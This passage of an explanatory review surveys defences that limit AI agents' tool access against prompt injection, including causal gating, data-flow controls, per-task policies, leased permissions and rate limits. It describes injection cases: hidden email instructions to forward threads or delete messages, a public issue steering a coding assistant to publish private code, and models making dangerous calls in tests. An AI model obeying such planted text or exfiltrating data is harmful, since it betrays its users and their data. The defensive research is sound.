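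The rule gives no protection if an attacker can add facts to the set. Iyer and Babu therefore let only **trusted sources** set authorisation facts: user confirmations, verification tools and the system's own checks. A tool that copies or summarises outside text can never set one. For example, a claim in an email that the recipient has been confirmed doesn't change *s*.

When the rule leaves the agent with no tool for the next step, the system shows the agent the least risky trusted tool that can supply a missing authorisation fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If no such tool exists, the system shows the agent no dangerous tools and asks a human for help.

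#### An email from Dana

Suppose a user tells the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. The system knows the mail folder and the sender's name. It shows the agent the tool for searching emails.
2. The search finds Dana's message, so the tool for reading it appears.
3. Reading the message sets the fact "recipient confirmed", which the system takes from verified data about the message and not from its text. The agent can now create a draft.
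4. With a draft and a confirmed recipient in the set, the tool for sending appears, and the agent sends the reply.

Suppose the user wants only a summary of the same email. The agent can search, read and summarise, but it isn't given the tool for sending because the goal doesn't require it. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole thread to an outside address, the agent may accept the instruction but cannot carry it out.

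#### Choosing between routes

An agent can often reach its goal in more than one way. The system gives each route a score and chooses the lowest:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps

In the experiments, every step has a cost of 1 and a risk of 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 4 (high), so one high-risk step adds more risk than two medium-risk steps. The operator sets λ according to how much inconvenience is acceptable for a safer route.

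Take a choice between one high-risk step and three low-risk steps. The short route scores 1 + 4λ and the long one scores 3. With λ at 0.25, the short route scores 2 and wins. With λ at 1, it scores 5 and loses. The threshold at which the system changes its preference is

λ† = (*L*(safe) − *L*(risky)) / 4

where *L* is the number of steps. Here it is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. In Iyer and Babu's tests, a safe route could be at most five steps longer than a risky one, which gives a threshold of 1.25. They set λ to 2.

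A low λ can reduce how many tasks the agent completes, but it does not make the agent unsafe, because the admissibility rule applies whatever the value of λ. When λ was 0.5, the agent still never saw a dangerous tool without authorisation. The system chose some routes that the rule then blocked, and the agent completed only 89% of its tasks.

### The test and its results

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation for it, or when the task didn't need it. They attacked each of these tasks with three versions of a planted instruction (a direct command, a role-play and a disguised text), for a total of 240 adversarial trials for each method.

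The agent in the main test was a simple script, not a language model. It obeyed every planted instruction as long as it could see the tool that the instruction named. The results with λ at 2 were:

| Method | Which tools the agent sees | Average number of medium- and high-risk tools visible | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | All 100 | 26.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword search | The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 1.00 |
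| State-aware | Those that could run now | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Causal filtering | Those that advance the task | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | Those that advance the task and have any authorisation they need | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Keyword search removed about 90% of the dangerous tools but stopped none of the attacks, because the tools it kept included the ones the attacker wanted. A company that trims its agent's tool list only to save money or reduce confusion may therefore gain very little security. Causal filtering and gating showed the agent almost the same number of dangerous tools on average, so the advantage of gating comes from when it shows them.

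The researchers then replaced the script with seven hosted models (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and three of Amazon's Nova models). They compared only causal filtering and gating, running 240 adversarial trials of each method on each model. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials under causal filtering and in none under gating. All seven completed every task that needed an authorised action. Gating used about 17% more tokens, mainly for the extra confirmation steps.

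#### Why the result is zero

An agent can't call a tool that the software refuses to run, so the zero follows from the design. The test usefully confirms that the program works as intended, but testing a hundred more models would presumably have given the same figure.

The 25% also follows from the design of the tasks. Twenty of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut that led causal filtering to show the dangerous tool too early, and each model called the tool whenever it appeared. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test program forced models to choose a tool, so they may have had little chance to refuse. The identical scores are better evidence about the tool lists than about how easily an attacker can deceive these models.

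The score of 1.00 with all tools visible should also be read with care, because it comes from a script that never resists an attack. In the data-agent experiments by Wang and colleagues, even the system easiest to hijack resisted 59% of attempts. A company that adopted gating for an agent running on a real model would start from a lower rate of successful attacks, so its improvement would be smaller than the drop from 1.00 to 0.00.

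Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and the tools returned fixed, simulated answers. They say the most important gap is that they did not test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. Their contracts are another possible weakness, because a dangerous tool loses its protection if an engineer labels it low risk. Two people labelled the tools separately, and the higher-risk label applied when they disagreed.

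Forged authorisation weakens the method. In a further 240 trials, the researchers let the planted text set the authorisation fact directly, and injection success rose from 0.00 to 0.25, the same as for causal filtering. The attacker still doesn't get all 100 tools, because causal filtering hides any tool that would not advance the task.

An attacker doesn't need to forge anything if the task authorises the dangerous tool. In the example of Dana's email, the planted instruction would still be in the agent's context when the sending tool becomes available. The contract requires a confirmed recipient, but it doesn't force the agent to send the message to that recipient or restrict what the message contains. Iyer and Babu state that their method doesn't cover misuse after authorisation or bad arguments to an authorised tool.

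For the retailer, gating would prevent only some of the harm. While the agent answered the attacker's email, it would have no access to the cloud console or the payment system, so it could not make a folder public or change a supplier's bank details. But it could still put contract details into an authorised reply, because answering suppliers is part of its job and the attacker, who wrote from a real address, may well count as a confirmed recipient.

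### Permissions that are dangerous only together

A risk label describes one tool at a time, but Iyer and Babu acknowledge that tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, as the two add-ons were in the Hermes test. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review each capability alone and in combination with others.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, builds on this concern to argue that least privilege alone is not enough. A conventional review considers permissions one by one, but an agent can use them in a chain. It can read the output of one system, write it to another, approve a request or pass work to a second agent. Each permission may be reasonable and necessary, and so pass the review, without anyone having examined the chain. Parisel concludes that companies should also assess what an agent's permissions make possible together, including through other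 agents it can influence. He calls this principle "least autonomy".

One objection is that good administrators already look at combinations of permissions. Under the long-established rule of separation of duty, for example, the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. Parisel cites work on separation of duty and presents least autonomy as a complement to existing access control. His argument is strongest against companies that grant an agent's permissions system by system, with a different administrator responsible for each, as the retailer did. He adds a way to measure how far an agent's permissions extend across an organisation.

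#### Measuring the distance between two resources

Parisel represents a company as a tree. In a simple version, the company as a whole is the root, at depth 0. Its departments are at depth 1, and each department's databases, mailboxes and other resources are below it. To compare two different resources, find the smallest unit that contains both and call its depth *D*. The distance between them is

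distance = 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Suppose the retailer's finance department owns the payment system and the store of supplier contracts, while the sales department owns the customer database.

- The payment system and the contracts are in the same department. The smallest unit containing both is finance, so *D* = 1 and the distance is 2^−3 = 0.125.
- The payment system and the customer database are in different departments. The smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so *D* = 0 and the distance is 2^−1 = 0.5.

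Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four. Parisel then multiplies the distance by a weight between 1 and 2, taken from the more sensitive of the two resources, and calls the result their compositional blast radius. A pair in one department scores between 0.125 and 0.25, and a pair in different departments scores between 0.5 and 1, so even the most sensitive pair within a department counts as less risky than any pair across two departments.

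The company next sets a maximum for each agent. The retailer's agent would exceed a limit of 0.4 because it can reach both the payment system and the customer database. The retailer could divide the work between two agents, but if one writes to a queue that the other reads, it may still be able to influence what the other does. Parisel therefore counts the second agent's permissions towards the first agent's total when the connection between them spans a large enough distance. In his worked example, one agent's own permissions span about 0.055, but the figure rises to 0.219 when he includes an agent in the engineering department that reads its output.

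For groups of agents, the company must also have approved every significant channel of influence, and no two agents may together be able to get around an approval or combine areas that policy keeps apart. The limit for individual agents does not depend on these conditions. Another agent in the example has no contact with other agents but still exceeds the limit of 0.5, with a score of 0.875.

Parisel reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows whether high scores predict harmful incidents. The formula also measures distance in the organisation rather than danger, and Parisel acknowledges that the model ignores the type of operation. Reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero because they concern the same resource, so the deletion at PocketOS would not have stood out. Reading and sending mail would also score zero if both belong to one mailbox, even though that combination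 let the Hermes agent leak contract details. The model seems better suited to finding agents that span too many departments than to approving agents that don't.

### Controls on where data may flow

Splitting permissions is not always practical. The retailer's agent may have to read a contract and write to the supplier for the same task. Data-flow controls let an agent keep both permissions but restrict what data can pass from one to the other.

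*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) applies this idea inside a database. A financial firm may let an analyst read its advisory data and its trading data, but forbid combining them because that could lead to insider trading. Ordinary access control can't express this rule, since it only determines which tables the analyst may read. Summers's system, Passant, rewrites each query before it runs so that the database also checks which rows contributed to each result.

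The check relies on provenance, a record of how a result came from its sources. Suppose a query matches an advisory row *a* with two trading rows, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and adds up the matches. Its provenance is

*a*·*t*₁ + *a*·*t*₂

where each product lists rows that the query combined. A rule against mixing the two kinds of data can reject any product that contains a row of each. The form of the expression needs some care, because databases rearrange queries to run them faster. The same result might come from *a*·(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which mentions three rows instead of four, so a rule that counted mentions could give different answers to the same question. Summers avoids this by defining rules over the fully multiplied-out list of products, which is the same in both cases.

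Similar rules can limit what an agent writes to a database. In one of the paper's examples, a tax agent turns receipts into business expenses, and the law allows it to deduct at most half the cost of a meal. If the agent tries to deduct more, the database leaves out that row. Another rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt, so the agent can't insert a purchase it has made up.

Earlier systems that recorded provenance slowed queries by between 20% and a factor of 10,000. Passant builds the checks into the query without storing the full record, and Summers measured almost no slowdown on five database engines. The checks also run without a language model, so hidden text cannot override them.

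Passant's main gap is that it examines one query at a time. An agent could read the advisory data with one query and the trading data with another, then combine them in its own context, where the database has no control. The calculation that revealed the Northmoor taxpayer's bill would also succeed, because the subtraction happens outside the database. Summers leaves rules that cover an agent's whole run to future work.

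Kim and colleagues address part of this gap with Prompt Flow Integrity, which splits the agent in two to control how text moves inside it. A trusted part plans the work and can use the privileged tools, while an untrusted part reads outside text and has few rights. When an email arrives, the trusted part gets only a reference to it, such as "item 7". It can pass that reference to another tool or ask the untrusted part to process the email, but it never reads the text, so a hidden instruction cannot directly influence its plan. The system also checks whether untrusted data is about to enter a privileged call, such as when a bank account number from an email would be passed to the payment system.

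On AgentDojo, this design reduced successful attacks to zero. An agent that did nothing would achieve the same, so the researchers also measured how often the agent did its work while resisting attacks. That rate rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% on AgentDojo, and from 2.63% to 67.79% on a set of operating-system tasks. The protected agent still failed to do its work in more than 40% of AgentDojo cases, and any company that uses such a design has to weigh those failures against the added security.

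Kim and colleagues mainly want to stop untrusted text from controlling privileged tools. The retailer also has to stop private data from leaving. A list of approved destinations, which OpenAI recommends for sensitive data, would be awkward for an agent that writes to unfamiliar suppliers every day. A rule about the data would suit it better, such as a ban on putting anything from the customer database in a message to an outside address. The agent could still read customer records and answer suppliers, but it could not send the supposed auditors their list.

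Enforcing that rule is harder for an agent than for a database. The sources of a query's results can be traced exactly, whereas any text in a model's context may influence anything the model writes. Kim and colleagues note that measuring this influence is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading customer records as if it contained them. The retailer would then have to start each supplier's question in a fresh context without customer data, so that ordinary replies aren't blocked for the rest of the day.

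## Deciding what access an agent needs when its task is not known in advance

Most of these controls assume that somebody knows what the task needs. The retailer can restrict its agent during a supplier query because it can describe that job beforehand, but many agents have no such job description. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. With an older type of GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A token limited to those would be much safer, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern a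 different repository.

Premise by premise, the objection to capability minimisation is:

1. To minimise an agent's access, somebody has to compare it with what the task requires.
2. A general-purpose agent is useful because it takes on tasks that nobody listed and chooses its steps as it learns more.
3. Nobody can therefore state the minimum before the agent starts.
4. Permissions fixed beforehand will be either broad enough for every task, which leaves an attacker plenty to use, or too narrow for some legitimate ones.
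5. Any adjustment during the task depends on what the agent has read, which may include an attacker's text.
6. Capability minimisation will therefore either protect very little or make the agent much less useful.

Ji and colleagues count every action beyond the minimum a task requires as privilege escalation, but they acknowledge that this minimum is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance".

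Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, even when every step is known. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that allow each operation. For 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and user directory, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and neither contained the other. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, an agent that has to read information about a BigQuery project can use either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. Which one counts as smaller depends on whether the company is more worried about changes or disclosure. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face such a choice.

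The same study also weakens the objection. When Xu simulated acquiring permissions one step at a time, the permissions acquired matched the minimum needed for the whole job in at least 98.8% of 23,448 Google workflows. Not knowing the later steps therefore adds little unnecessary access, at least where a service offers permissions as narrow as Google's. The harder problem is deciding whether each new step is legitimate.

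Researchers have proposed several ways to set the limits:

| Approach | Who sets the limits | When | What an attacker could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles or rules | Administrators | Before deployment | Only how the agent uses the access it has |
| A policy for each task | A language model; a person or preset rule approves additions | At the start and after tool calls | The additions that the model proposes |
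| Permissions calculated from a plan | A solver; the user approves the result | Whenever the plan needs more access | The plan |
| Policies learned from past runs | Software that analyses logs | After a trial period | The logs, if the attacker is active during the trial |
| Access that expands and contracts | The owner and security team set outer limits; software grants access within them | Before and during the task | The agent's requests |

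### Fixed roles and rules

The simplest method is to give the agent a role, as companies do with employees. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects that the agent then has every tool the role might need, whatever its current task. Noyan would use the role only as an upper limit on access. A classifier would select the access for each task, and company policy would forbid certain combinations.

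Fixed rules can also work without any knowledge of the task. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system in which administrators label every agent, tool and document database in advance. The system applies rules based on these labels to allow each path between them, block it or refer it to the user. No attack succeeded on the two benchmarks used to test its security, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one.

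SEAgent does this without finding the minimum access a task needs. The agent can still take an unnecessary action if no rule forbids it, even though Ji and colleagues would call that action an escalation. The result also depends on the labels being correct and on the tools coming from a trusted supplier, which they assume.

### A policy written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the permissions. The model first receives only the user's request and the list of tools, with no outside text. It writes rules that name the permitted tools and the arguments they may take, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows.

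Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages.
3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
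4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt.

The hidden instruction might also persuade the model to propose a rule for sending email. To prevent this, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

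*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

In words, the model can remove permissions freely, but it cannot add any without approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, with little effect on the number of tasks the agent completed. In these tests, the researchers approved every addition automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the quality of the policies the model wrote. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

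A policy written from the request alone and never updated still reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is evidence against the fourth premise, because the request often contained enough information to set useful limits. But AgentDojo consists of fairly well-defined office and travel tasks, and Shi and colleagues assume that the request is trustworthy. The retailer's agent often starts work in response to a stranger's email, so it may have no trusted request to base its first policy on.

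### Permissions calculated from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions. The agent submits a plan of tool calls, and the system looks up which OAuth scopes allow each one. It then chooses the scopes that minimise

total cost = Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

where *x*(*s*) is 1 if the system selects scope *s* and 0 if it does not. The selected scopes must together allow every call in the plan, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan contains two calls. One scope allows both calls and ten other operations, so it costs 12. Two narrower scopes allow one of the calls each and cost 3 and 4. The solver selects the narrower pair, for a total of 7.

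The number of operations a permission allows is a crude measure of its danger. In Xu's BigQuery example, minimising that number would give the agent a permission with 286 operations that lets it change data, instead of a read-only one with 565. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure.

The user can grant the selected scopes once, for the session, permanently or not at all. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and blocks any call outside the granted scopes. A planted instruction can still change the agent's plan. In one example, an email about a film night contains instructions for the agent to delete the message after replying and to add this step to its plan. The solver correctly determines that deletion requires full mailbox access, and the user then has to notice that a simple reply should not need that access.

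MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes, leading commercial models found the least-privileged sufficient set in 70% to 83% of cases and open-source models in 20% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks the agent completes with it, so its security is hard to compare with Progent's.

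### Policies learned from past runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy from an agent's behaviour during a trial period. The software records which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what inputs, and afterwards allows only the sequences that occurred in the trial. It generalises from similar inputs, so the agent might be able to email any address at the company's own domain, including ones it did not email in the trial.

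In tests on a research assistant and an IT support agent, after 60 normal runs of each, AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 malicious or misleading inputs. It wrongly blocked eight of 80 further normal runs, and another six failed because the agent's model made mistakes such as inventing file names.

This method suits an agent whose future work resembles its past work. A new kind of legitimate request may not match the learned patterns and so may fail, which is the situation the objection describes. The patterns can also be too loose. After only ten runs, they accepted almost any text. One published policy is meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but its pattern as printed also accepts any other path without spaces, so the agent could read text files elsewhere.

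Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the agent during the trial. If somebody did, the system could learn the attack as normal behaviour. Administrators can reduce this danger by reviewing the logs or discarding rare inputs, but discarding rare inputs also makes the system more likely to block unusual legitimate work later.

### Access that expands during a task

The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues lets an agent start with a small baseline of access and request more as it works. The owner sets an outer limit, and the organisation's security team forbids certain combinations of access, such as the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. A separate program grants each request as a lease that expires, so access returns to the baseline unless the agent asks again.

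The agent also sees a price for each extra permission, which the program deducts from a budget. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

price = total power / (1 − φ)

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The permissions an agent holds use up units each minute equal to their total power divided by 1 − φ, where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would contain if the new request were granted. Suppose the coding assistant has read public issues, which are untrusted input, and now has to fix the build. Permission to read the code uses 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises φ to 2/3, so reading and writing together use 4 / (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. In a simulated example, the assistant reads the code first, requests write access only when it is ready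 to make the repair and gives it back six minutes later.

In a second simulation, a public issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant obtains read access to eight private repositories, but the program blocks its request for the access needed to publish their contents. The program blocks the request again after the read access has ended, because the session's history still includes both untrusted text and private data. The same rule would stop the retailer's agent from sending the customer list to the supposed auditors, but it would also stop the agent from reading a supplier's email, checking the contract and replying, unless the owner made an exception.

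Both simulations use invented prices, and Parkinson and colleagues report no measurements of security or task success. An agent might also ignore the prices. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of this idea on eight models. Each of 544 scenarios offered six tools that could do the job, but three had far more privilege than necessary. For instance, to change an employee's manager, the agent could use the normal HR form or overwrite the record in the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

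Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Similar labels with irrelevant information did not, so the models were responding to the content. In most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until every ordinary tool had failed once. The best result came from combining the labels with an instruction to prefer least privilege, which raised the share of scenarios one model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the remaining scenarios, that model used a powerful tool or did not finish, so labels cannot replace enforced limits.

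### Whether narrower access makes an agent less useful

The results for Progent and SEAgent suggest that limits need not make an agent much less useful, though AgentGuardian blocked one in ten normal runs. *Sophrosyne* (Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan, 2026) examines more closely what happens when an agent gets its information in smaller pieces.

The researchers studied agents that turn questions into database queries. Before writing a query, an agent has to find the right tables. A coarse-grained interface gives it the description of every table and column at once. A fine-grained one gives it a list of table names and lets it inspect the tables individually. Agents using the fine-grained interface made up to 65% more inspections than the correct query required, and they sometimes included irrelevant tables in their queries. The coarse-grained interface avoids this search, but the researchers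 estimate that it uses up to 5.7 times as many tokens for table descriptions as necessary, compared with up to twice as many for the fine-grained one.

Sophrosyne keeps the fine-grained interface and adds advice. Along with the table names, the agent receives a list of tables that are probably irrelevant to the question. The researchers tested three models on 157 questions without advice, with Sophrosyne's advice, and with perfect advice taken from the correct answers:

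| Model | No advice | Sophrosyne's advice | Perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.4% | 42.7% | 45.9% |

The advice reduced unnecessary inspections by a factor of up to 4.6 and improved every model's accuracy. But the gains from Sophrosyne's own advice were two to six more correct answers out of 157, which could partly be due to chance. The study did not measure accuracy with the coarse-grained interface, so it does not show that inspecting tables one at a time is less accurate than seeing them all at once.

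Steering an agent away from irrelevant material therefore seems to help it a little, but that doesn't justify turning the advice into permissions. Sophrosyne identified 82.5% of the tables that the questions required and wrongly listed the rest, about one in six, as irrelevant. An agent that receives bad advice can still inspect the table, but it could not answer the question correctly if the company had blocked that table.

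Narrowing an agent's access is useful when it removes what the agent doesn't need, but harmful when someone has misjudged that need. Surapani and colleagues want tests of least privilege to measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. They note that the field has no agreed criteria for such tests, so it is hard to tell how often the objection's final premise is true.

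### Why companies keep granting broad access

Excess access is common even where the task is predictable, so uncertainty about future tasks is unlikely to explain all of it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

Zhu and colleagues observe that people who build their own agents often grant them full access to avoid configuring permissions for each application by hand. Commercial products can also request more access than they need. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The permissions included changing and deleting mail, although the connector offered only reading.

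Coarse permissions make it harder to limit an agent's access. A standard Slack permission lets an agent message anyone in the workspace, even if it only needs to contact one person. Even when a narrower permission exists, the service may not make the difference clear. Xu found two Microsoft permissions that both allow a program to list and create OAuth grants. One gives access to 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a program can call a service) and the other to 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege rating, so an administrator who relied on the rating would have no reason to choose the narrower one.

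Companies also let agents inherit their users' permissions. This stops a junior analyst from using an agent to reach tax records, but a senior manager's agent can do everything the manager can, regardless of the task it was given.

Requiring approval for extra access leads to **approval fatigue**, in which people faced with many requests stop reading them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that between 18% and 60% of requests required confirmation, depending on the user's attitude. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" had to confirm only the first few, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had asked for. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its requests, so it would be unwise to rely on most people being more careful than that simulated user.

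Sending owners fewer, more informative requests might help. In the simulated theft of private code, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's system combines 22 requests into one, which tells the owner that an agent asked to summarise issues is requesting access to 22 private repositories. This combined request is much harder to approve by habit than 22 separate prompts, though nobody has tested this on real owners.

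For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. Nine described controlling which data their agents could reach or which tools they could call. Some matched the agent's permissions to the user's, and one prevented an agent from using a confidential sales database and Google Search together. Each interview examined in detail only one risk the developer had tried to reduce, so other products may have had access controls that nobody mentioned.

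Twelve of the developers said that safety measures could make an agent perform worse, and 22 mentioned the engineering work involved. One of them said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another ten said that such measures competed with business priorities. A company faces these drawbacks immediately, whereas the benefit is preventing an incident that might never have happened.

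Fifteen of the developers had made their agents more predictable by fixing some of the actions or responses in advance. One replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Fixing behaviour in advance avoids the objection by giving up some of the flexibility described in its second premise. That loss may be small for routine office work. The retailer could run its weekly payments as a fixed workflow with access to the payment system, and let a more flexible agent without that access handle the mail.

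## Limits on how many operations an agent can carry out

Even after a company has removed all unnecessary access, an agent can misuse the access that remains. If the hypothetical retailer's agent has to look up customers to answer their questions, an attacker may be able to make it look up thousands of them. A rate limit caps how many operations the agent can carry out per unit of time, which slows misuse but doesn't prevent it. Software outside the model enforces the cap.

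Engineers often combine rate limits with four other controls. For the retailer's customer database, they might look like this:

| Control | What it caps | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Operations per unit of time | 100 queries an hour | Theft that continues for weeks |
| Budget | The total number, volume or value of operations, with no refill | 500 records for one task | Harm that fits within the total |
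| Concurrency limit | Operations in progress at the same moment | Two queries at once | A long series of short queries |
| Timeout | The duration of one operation or task | Cancel a query after 30 seconds | Quick operations that do harm |
| Automatic cut-off, or circuit breaker | Nothing until a condition is met, then everything | Suspend the agent after three refused queries in a minute | Misuse that never meets the condition |

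A timeout would have freed LAMBDA, the data agent that hung for half an hour on one expensive query. A rate limit would not.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (These tokens are only counters, unrelated to credentials or fragments of text.) It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens. This is the burst allowance.
2. Software adds tokens at a steady rate *r* and discards any that don't fit.
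3. Each operation removes one token before it runs.
4. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the operation or holds it until the next token arrives.

During a period of length *T*, the agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, and those that arrive during the period, which is at most *rT*. Therefore

operations in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*

Suppose the retailer sets *b* = 50 and *r* = 100 an hour for the customer database. An attacker redirects an agent that runs at 10 operations a second, and two hours pass before somebody stops it. The agent uses up the burst allowance in about five seconds and can then make one query every 36 seconds, so it can make 50 + 100 × 2 = 250 queries. Without the limit, it could make 72,000.

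The formula also shows which setting to reduce. After half an hour, the refill has supplied as many operations as the burst allowance. If the retailer usually takes longer than that to respond, a lower refill rate or a faster response will help most. If it responds within ten minutes, the agent can make at most 66 queries, 50 of them from the burst allowance.

Some systems instead reset the count of operations every hour, which is simpler but less strict. An agent with a limit of 100 an hour could make 100 queries just before eleven o'clock and another 100 just after, which at full speed takes 20 seconds.

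The reduction from 72,000 to 250 is possible only if legitimate work needs few queries. If the agent had to query the database several times a second, this limit would nearly halt its work within a minute. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security, recommends basing thresholds on records of normal use or the expected workload. The retailer would probably need a generous limit for reading mail and a much stricter one for changing bank details.

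### How slowing an agent helps

In its entry on excessive agency, OWASP lists rate limiting among the measures that will not prevent the problem but can reduce the damage. OWASP reasons that fewer harmful actions can happen in a given time, so there is more opportunity to discover them through monitoring before the damage becomes serious. For its example of an email assistant, it suggests a limit on sending mail.

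A company can estimate the benefit by working out how many operations an attack needs. OWASP gives the example of an attack that takes 10,000 interactions with a model. At one a minute, it would last about 167 hours, or roughly a week. With a token bucket, an attack that needs *N* operations takes at least

(*N* − *b*) / *r*

With the token bucket above, the 2,000 queries needed to copy the retailer's customer database would take (2,000 − 50) / 100 = 19.5 hours instead of about three minutes. Most respondents in the EMA survey said they needed hours to contain an agent, so the limit could give them enough time to stop it before it had copied everything.

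But the extra time is useful only if somebody is monitoring the agent. A rate limit that silently slowed the agent at WorkOS might have removed the surge of queries that exposed it. OWASP therefore says that any breach of a limit must be logged and may need to start an incident response. A refused query is also easier to interpret than a surge, because an agent should rarely reach a well-chosen limit.

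### What to count

The 250 queries sound harmless until one asks what they return. At 1,000 records each, they yield 250,000 customer records, an eighth of the database. If the retailer counted records instead of queries, with the same settings, the agent could take only 250 records in two hours. The most useful unit depends on the system:

- **Calls** are easy to count in any system, but a call can be of any size.
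- **Records** suit databases, where the main danger is reading or changing too many rows.
- **Bytes** suit file stores, where one document may hold more than a thousand database rows.
- **Money** suits payments, since one transfer can cost more than a hundred others.
- **Recipients** suit email, because a single call can send a message to 5,000 addresses.

Computing load needs to be measured separately from the number of calls. Wang and colleagues describe a request to compare every customer with every similar customer, which on a table of 30 million rows can produce a single query that exhausts the database's memory. They also describe an agent that keeps loosening its search criteria and running more queries, each using little compute, because the user asked it to miss nothing. A limit on the compute used by each query would catch the first problem, and a limit on the total for the task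 would end the second.

The security company Invicti reports a similar change in OWASP's 2026 list, which moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth. Counting requests is no longer considered sufficient, because attackers can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. In the new entry, OWASP asks for spending caps, limits based on the amount of text a model processes, and circuit breakers for agents.

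A token bucket can use any of these units. A query that returns 1,000 records removes 1,000 tokens. The software may not know in advance how many records a query will return, but it can tell the database to return no more than the number of tokens left. Many databases can run a change or deletion provisionally, count the affected records and undo everything if the number is too high.

### Whose operations to count

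A limit also needs a scope, and each obvious choice leaves a gap:

| Scope | What it contains | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One runaway task | Starts another session |
| Agent | All the sessions of one agent | Gets the work done by several agents |
| User | Everything done for one person | Uses several accounts |
| Whole fleet | All of the company's agents together | Stays below a total that has to be high enough for everyone |

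OWASP recommends limits for each user, API key or session, as well as an overall limit across all of them. For agents, it also recommends caps on tool calls and requests to outside services, with tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content. The retailer's agent reads mail from strangers, so the tighter caps apply to it.

The scopes work best in combination. Before running a query, the software can require one token each from the session's, the agent's and the fleet's buckets, and refuse the query if any bucket is empty. An attacker who starts a new session then gets a full session bucket, but this does not refill the agent's bucket.

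Per-user limits are less useful at the retailer than in a company where employees type requests, because much of the agent's work begins with a stranger's email. The nearest equivalent is a limit for each sender, but one person can easily create many email addresses. For the similar problem with accounts, OWASP recommends identity checks and other measures that make it harder to open many of them.

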